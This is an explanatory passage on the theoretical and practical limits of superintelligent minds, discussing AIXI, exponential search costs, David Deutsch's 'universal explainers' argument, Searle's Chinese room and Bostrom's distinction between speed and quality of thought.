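Some limits would apply to any mind, regardless of funding. Signals can't travel faster than light, and a region of space with a finite amount of energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Many experiments, such as a drug trial that follows patients for five years, take time that no amount of thought can save. Measurements are never perfectly precise, and no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

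The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, a weighted average of an agent's performance across environments, has a maximum. A theoretical agent called AIXI reaches it. AIXI treats each environment's weight as the probability of facing that environment, updates those probabilities after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation. But there is no reason to think that people are near the maximum.

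Extra speed helps little with some problems. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no choices is to try all $2^n$ combinations. A computer a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more choices in the same time, because $2^{30}$ is about a billion. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need 94 years to try every combination of 200 choices. A superintelligence with no better method would fail at large puzzles of this kind, just as people do.

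Hard problems often have a better method or a good enough answer. Playing provably perfect chess would require an impossibly large search, but as Genewein and colleagues observe, programs play extremely well with very little computing. They conclude that theoretical limits are rarely a guide to what a superintelligence could do in practice. Beliefs about which problems are hard can also be wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with its size.

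### Could machines understand things that people can't?

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that machines could think faster than people, but denies that they could think in a fundamentally better way. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. His argument starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program too. So if a machine's thinking is a computation, a person could in principle carry it out, using notebooks and computers to make up for a lack of memory or speed. Deutsch likens the claim that some explanations would still be beyond us to belief in the supernatural.

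Lloyd and Reilly similarly think the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle suggests that people and their computers can in principle understand all physical systems. History offers some support, since people have learned quantum mechanics with brains that evolved long before anyone needed it.

Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference by imagining a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Searle used the example to argue that computers don't understand anything, but it raises a difficulty for Deutsch even if Searle was wrong about that. A clerk could check a formal proof of 17 million lines by applying the rules of logic one line at a time. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, this would take more than 16 years. The clerk would then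 know that the proof was valid but might have no idea why it worked. Universality guarantees that a person can follow the steps, but understanding may require holding many of them in mind at once.

Deutsch could reply that the clerk should study the proof instead, break it into larger ideas and learn those. People understand long proofs this way now, and it may always work. But nobody has shown that every explanation divides into pieces small enough for a human mind. Notebooks and computers can store the pieces, but they don't enlarge the part of the mind that has to see how the pieces fit together.

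The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that minds can differ in quality as well as speed. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster would still not discover calculus. Deutsch answers that people crossed a threshold that chimpanzees never reached, and that there is no further one. That is possible, and it resembles von Neumann's view that machines above a certain level of complexity can build anything. But von Neumann had a design showing how his machine would do it, and nobody has a comparable account of how people understand things.

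If Deutsch is right, machines could still be far more capable than people, because capability depends on getting results, usually by a deadline. A person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of work by a computer running at $10^{15}$ operations a second. A machine that thought exactly as people do, but a million times faster, could do a century's thinking in 53 minutes, although it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.
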